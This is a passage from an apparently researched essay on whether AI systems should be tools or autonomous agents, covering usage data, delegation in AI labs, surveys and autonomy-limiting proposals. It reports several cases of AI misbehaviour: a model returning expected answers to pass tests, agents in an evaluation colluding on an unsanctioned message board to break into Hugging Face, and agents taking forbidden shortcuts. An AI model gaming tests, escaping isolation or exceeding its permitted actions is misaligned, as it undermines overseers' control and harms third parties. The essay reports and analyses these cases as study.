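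Byrnes gave two reasons why the agreement might be easier to keep at that point. First, the rule would be simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." An outside auditor has some chance of checking this, whereas nobody has a clear measure of whether an agent's effects on the world are small enough. Second, a rogue employee could easily delete the code that makes a safe agent ask for permission, but turning an oracle into an agent would take more work.

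Byrnes assumed that researchers already knew how to build an honest oracle. He offered the argument with low confidence and noted in 2022 that it no longer reflected his thinking. One commenter replied that keeping a person in the loop may make little difference in practice. The commenter added that a company that has improved its AI step by step will insist that the next upgrade is still narrow AI, especially if its competitors are about to make the same upgrade.

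Language models have weakened both of Byrnes's reasons. The barrier between an oracle and an agent is low if a short scaffold can turn a chat model into an agent, although a company that keeps its model on its own servers can still control who connects what to it. The rule about pixels doesn't cover a program that reads the screen. The refund labeller would satisfy the rule because it displays one word, even though the script behind it paid out the money. A workable rule would have to cover the software that receives the output and address Armstrong's point that the best plan a tool produces may be to turn the tool into an agent.

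### Delegation in chat and coding

Data on how people use AI come mostly from developers, and each developer's data cover only its own users. For ordinary chat, these data don't show a clear move towards agents. In "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified messages sent up to mid-2025. About 49 per cent asked for information or advice, 40 per cent asked for a piece of work such as a draft, and 11 per cent did neither. The first category was growing faster than the second. Even a draft is the output of a tool if the user decides whether to send it.

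Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, recorded a shift towards automation during 2025 and then back towards collaboration. Conversations in which the user handed over a task rose from 27 per cent around the start of the year to 39 per cent in August. Together with other kinds of automation, they made up about half of conversations that month, slightly more than those in which the user and Claude worked on a task together. By November, collaborative conversations were ahead again, at 52 per cent to 45 per cent for automated ones.

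Businesses that connected Claude to their own software delegated much more, with automation making up about 77 per cent of that use in August 2025. This is unsurprising, because companies usually write such software to save staff from reading and copying each answer.

Delegation has grown more clearly in coding. Anthropic's "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice" (2026) reports that the 99.9th percentile for the length of uninterrupted work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, though the difference may also arise because people who enjoy delegating are more likely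 to keep using the product.

The "2025 AI Agent Index", compiled by academic researchers, looks at products rather than users. It documented 30 prominent agents and found that those built to operate a web browser generally worked with little human involvement. Because it includes only agents, it can't show what share of AI products are tools.

### Delegation inside AI companies

The strongest data on delegation come from the companies that build the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of coding agents with the working time of the company's research staff. The agents' total was smaller before June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

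Running time doesn't measure useful work, since an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to the total. OpenAI also looked at whether tasks succeeded, and found that more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

A follow-up in November, *The jagged frontier*, estimated how often the agents finished tasks unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

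| Time a person would need | Finished unaided in March 2026 | Finished unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. Suppose agents always finish 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from 26 to 72 per cent of the total, the overall rate rises from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely in seven months, especially since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. But a smaller shift could explain part of the rise.

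Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar trend at the company, which is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind this figure.

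In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that returning to tools would be very unpopular. Using agents may also bring a competitive advantage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Rundown AI reports that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although this was not a controlled experiment.

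These findings support Gwern's argument for coding and AI research. Both fields suit agents unusually well, because the work happens on computers and a program can often test the result. The companies also have an interest in showing what the agents can do, because they build them.

Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions has also held up so far. High-level planning accounted for very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and the company says people still set research priorities and decide whether to release a system. At Anthropic, Claude once diagnosed a broken pipeline, fixed it and tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. But an engineer who didn't take part in the diagnosis may have little basis for refusing to deploy the fix.

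Tools may also become more like agents without anyone asking for it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that models tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made a program pass its tests by returning the expected answers directly. The experiments on reward training support a narrower claim, that training on a flawed test makes a model aim to pass that test. If Anyone Builds It has stronger support for its claim that companies build agents deliberately, because users want them and investors are enthusiastic.

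Agents can do harm that a tool could not do by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that most people want more control over AI, though few ask directly about tools and agents. In "How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence" (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives or were comfortable with the amount they had. Fifty-five per cent of the public and 57 per cent of the experts wanted more, even though the experts were far more optimistic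 about AI in general. But people who want more control might want a way to opt out of AI in a search engine, not a ban on agents.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines two different positions, and a company that believes it can prove its system safe could accept the first. The question was about how capable an AI is, not whether it acts by itself.

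For "Future of Work with AI Agents" (2025), Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers favoured having an AI do about 46 per cent of the tasks for them, assuming it could do them completely. They also chose from five levels of human involvement, ranging from none to full control. In 47 of the occupations, the most common choice was the middle level, an equal partnership. Workers often wanted more human involvement than a panel of AI experts considered necessary.

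These answers don't predict what people will use. The workers were imagining a system that could do the whole task, and most had probably never used one. Someone who prefers an equal partnership may hand over the whole job once the agent has proved reliable. Employees may also have no choice if their employer or a competitor decides to automate the task first.

### Proposals to limit autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They ranked systems by autonomy, from those that simply process text to agents that write and run their own code without fixed limits, and opposed only the last kind. Their position allows most current products. But NVIDIA's standard looks mainly at a system's tools, so under it a simple script connected to a bank account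 may need more restriction than an agent in a sealed test environment.

In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI is most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at once. He wanted society to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these properties. The Scientist AI is one attempt at such a system. His proposals for enforcing this limit include caps on computing power and stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three.

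A cap on computing power is attractive because large computers are easier to find than lines of code. In 2019, a commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested controlling access to chips, but warned that unused hardware could make later progress more sudden. A cap applies equally to a tool and an agent that run the same model. It limits how capable either can be, but liability law and inspections would have to address autonomy.

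Partial restrictions may also move work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model to more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning for this class of model fell by 59 per cent, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The restriction may still have achieved its purpose, since it targeted the riskiest model. A similar rule applied to one company or country could shift the work to its competitors.

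Other proposals are based more on ethics than on the danger of losing control. The philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas argue that AI should be an intelligent tool that helps people flourish, not a substitute for human agency. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, cites them to support a stronger claim, that AI is in fact a tool. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and reflects on itself, which she says machines can't do. By that definition, the programs that broke into Hugging Face were also tools, so a regulator could not use the label to decide which systems to restrict. Margaryan's warning about dependence is more useful in practice. It also applies to systems that only give advice, because people who rely on them may lose the ability to judge that advice.

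Large companies have so far preferred to put limits on agents. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability and autonomy, according to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control". Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement would rule out the forbidden shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw agents take when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, so it is a statement of intent.
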